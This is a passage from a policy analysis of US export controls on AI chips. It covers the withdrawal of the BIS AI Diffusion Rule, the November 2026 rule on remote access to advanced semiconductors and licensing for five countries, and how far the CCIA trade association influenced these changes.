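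In the joint letter that NFTC (2025) published, the signatories complained that BIS had not consulted industry or academia. The rule's defenders could point to consultation within the government, but that doesn't answer the complaint. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes the rule as the result of a broad process involving several agencies.

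BIS delayed compliance until May, which gave Chinese companies four months' notice in which to stockpile chips. Preventing such stockpiling might otherwise have justified secrecy. BIS could have published a proposal in January, taken comments for two months and still issued a binding rule by May, although the Trump administration would then have decided whether to issue it.

The Trump administration did not seek public comment either before it stopped enforcing the rule. It announced the decision in a press release. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announced policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

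## The withdrawal of the rule and what replaced it

The Trump administration took eighteen months to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it, but this did not change the regulations. On 19 November 2026, BIS removed most of the rule from the regulations through another interim final rule, which also added new controls.

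### Eighteen months on the books

BIS's press release of May 2025 exists in two versions, which GAO compared in its decision a year later. In the web version, dated 13 May, the Commerce Department "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF, dated 12 May, it "initiated" one. The PDF's wording was more accurate. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process of writing a new regulation, and that the AI Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished.

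Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule took effect immediately. In response to a request that Senator Elizabeth Warren made in November 2025, GAO found that Commerce should have submitted the decision to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed, because Commerce had set aside the rule's obligations for everyone. It contrasted this with the Education Department's year of leniency for student borrowers, who faced no penalties for missed payments but still owed the money and the interest. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the decision as an internal matter.

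Exporters meanwhile had to decide how far to rely on a press release, and the law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters also could not be sure that an older and more important control still applied. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that this requirement was still in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces that guidance to an ambiguity created by the rollback. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) points out that the non-enforcement policy covered only requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced.

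BIS was still trying to keep chips from China. It issued three guidance documents with the May 2025 announcement. They included the warning about Huawei's chips and also covered the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models and the warning signs of diversion. Kharon saw them as a narrower focus on China's access. But in January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips.

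The replacement rule was slow to appear. BIS had promised a "much simpler rule", but in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda it referred to rescinding only "portions" of the old one. According to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the federal rulemaking blog Chemical Facility Security News, the White House budget office received a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026. The rule BIS issued in November has a different title and regulatory number, so it was probably a separate project.

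### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 19 November, removed the worldwide licence requirement on which the old system rested. According to Gayed's newsletter for investors, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), the deletions included the country caps, the exception for allied buyers and the exception for small orders. BIS also abolished the licence requirement for model weights, one of the largest changes in the rescission, although CCIA had never publicly objected to that requirement.

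Gayed is less clear about validated end users. He writes in one place that BIS deleted the limits on how many chips data centre operators could hold, and in another that it deleted the whole framework for approving the operators.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) identifies two provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS kept. One is a licence exception for chip manufacturing, which TechNet had asked Commerce to preserve. The other gives BIS jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. BIS no longer requires a licence for most destinations, but it can impose a licence requirement without first extending its jurisdiction. This jurisdiction matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's leading chips.

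#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The main new control concerns cloud computing. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent time on them in, for example, Malaysia. BIS had allowed this in an advisory opinion of January 2009, which it reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had not considered providing computing capacity remotely to be an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

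BIS did not formally abandon that view. It now regulates the chips according to how a data centre will use them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, less than half the number a single buyer could have received each year under the old exception for small orders. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts data centres that share workloads as a single system, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's workloads across linked sites.

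Data centre operators may also need a licence. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, it must apply for a licence then. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. The control covers chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so it does not appear to stop the same Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

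BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it considered them less of a security threat. CSIS had expected ByteDance to be a major tenant of Malaysian data centres. Under the exemption, ByteDance could still use rented chips to recommend videos on TikTok, but a data centre would need a licence to rent it the same chips for training a large language model. BIS will therefore have to rely on operators to know what their customers are running.

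#### Five countries

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security advisor. All five countries had been in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier, but before that rule their companies could generally buy these chips without a licence.

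The requirement does not apply to buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent company there, provided the exporter files reports. Gayed says these reports are monthly and were first due on 1 December. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. Exports to countries that have been subject to licensing since 2023, which have included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, still need licences.

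Gayed calls the November rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, which is fair if it is compared with the AI Diffusion Rule as written. But nobody had been enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, so the November rule was a new restriction for a Malaysian company that had been buying chips freely, or a cloud provider with Chinese customers.

### How the new rule compares with CCIA's objections

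CCIA had complained that the AI Diffusion Rule reached far beyond America's adversaries, and the rule's withdrawal has removed most of that problem. A Polish company that wants 100,000 H100s no longer faces a cap of 50,000, and it needs no licence unless it plans to give Chinese companies access above the new limit. An American cloud company can also build abroad without keeping to the 7 per cent limit for any one country.

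However, cloud companies have lost some freedom over whom they serve. The new control also applies to data centres in allied countries, so a provider in Frankfurt needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to 1,000 H100s. The provider must also investigate who owns its customers. In January 2025, CCIA criticised the burden on American companies that deploy chips abroad. The new requirements are narrower, but they fall on the same part of the industry.

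BIS now singles out far fewer partners. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland no longer rank below Germany. But the new list of five countries includes Thailand and Brazil, both of which the United States has designated as major non-NATO allies. Brazil is in Latin America and the other four are in Asia, two of the regions where the coalition had feared resentment. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

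Companies from allied countries have a separate complaint. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a British or Japanese cloud company could have sought universal status on much the same terms as an American one. In the five countries, it must now apply for licences that its American competitor does not need. The new system therefore favours CCIA's largest members over these companies.

BIS again issued a complex interim final rule without first publishing a proposal, the procedure CCIA had objected to, and it gave companies less time than the Biden administration had. In January 2025, companies had 120 days to comment before they had to comply. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS released it, with comments due by 19 January 2027. Apart from the 90 days for existing data centre services, the main relief was a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

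BIS also distanced itself from the rule's text. Its press release (BIS, 2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The industry had accused BIS of failing to consult it, and the attribution leaves unclear whom it should have lobbied.

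### How much influence did CCIA have?

The reasons BIS gave in May 2025 resemble those of CCIA and its allies. BIS and the associations all warned that the rule would damage relations with partners, objected to its complexity, and wanted the United States to remain dominant in AI. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation".

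But BIS adopted only part of the coalition's case. It did not repeat the coalition's complaint that the Biden administration had failed to consult industry. The coalition wanted American companies to compete with Chinese suppliers by selling more freely, whereas BIS also tried to deter buyers from using Huawei's chips at all.

Even a closer match would prove little, because many others had made the same arguments. The timing also suggests that the arguments alone were not enough. The Biden administration issued the rule despite the coalition's letter, and it was the Trump administration that dropped it. Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, so he had little commitment to Biden's policy.

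The rule's withdrawal was still uncertain after Trump took office. CSIS had expected him to keep the caps, and he left the rule in place for almost four months, until the approaching compliance date forced a decision. During those months, several people and companies had better access to the administration than CCIA did, or asked for something closer to what the administration eventually did.

Nvidia made most of the chips that the rule restricted, and it publicly called the rule "misguided" the day it was released. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House at the end of January 2025. That access let Nvidia explain directly to the president what the rule's caps would cost it. Access did not always get Nvidia what it wanted, since the administration restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in April.

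The withdrawal matched the request of the seven Republican senators more closely than it matched CCIA's. The senators had asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule before 15 May, and BIS announced on 13 May that it would do so. CCIA had asked only for a careful review. Because the withdrawal went further than that, it is weak evidence that CCIA caused it.

Deals in the Gulf may also have influenced the decision. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and Nvidia said it would supply 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Saudi Arabia's cap would have covered only about 13,000. The deal could have gone ahead under the rule if Humain had become a validated end user, which would have allowed it to install all 18,000 from the third quarter of 2025. Withdrawing the rule did not authorise the sale, since exports to Saudi Arabia still needed a licence. But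 the caps would have been awkward to defend in Riyadh, especially with larger projects under discussion in the Emirates.

CCIA probably had some influence as part of this wider campaign. It helped show that cloud companies and chip makers both opposed the rule, which made it harder for officials to dismiss the criticism as Nvidia's alone. Showing that CCIA played a larger role would require evidence that officials acted on its statement or its March filing, and BIS mentioned neither in its announcement.

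The November 2026 rule had a different immediate cause. Stan reports that Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. But BIS had almost certainly begun work on it earlier, since Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had generally expected some of the changes, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited".

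If CCIA's members influenced that rule, the most likely sign is the exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States, which benefits Amazon, Google and Meta. But the administration had its own reasons for the exclusion, since it wanted to spread American technology and can supervise American companies more easily than foreign ones.

### CCIA's position since the announcement

After the administration abandoned the caps, CCIA turned to what should replace them. Its December 2025 filing supported the validated end user programme and more resources for BIS. CCIA had been less favourable to the programme in January, when it criticised the requirements the programme would impose on American cloud providers.

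CCIA opposed requiring chips to report their location or to include "kill switches" that could disable them remotely. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring the same idea. Supporters see location checks as a way to catch smuggling without restricting sales to whole countries.

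CCIA also opposed narrow country lists, an objection that would apply to the AI Diffusion Rule's list of 18 favoured allies. Its positions are consistent, but they leave the government with few tools. If BIS neither tracks chips nor distinguishes sharply between countries, it has to judge each buyer. One way to do that is to grant validated status, which requires staff to inspect data centres and check their reports.

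The November rule gave CCIA only part of what it had asked for. BIS again treated some countries differently from their neighbours, and it may have closed the validated end user programme to data centres. American companies need that programme less now that they can supply their own data centres in most countries without a licence. Searches turn up no CCIA statement on the rule, but CCIA can comment until 19 January 2027.
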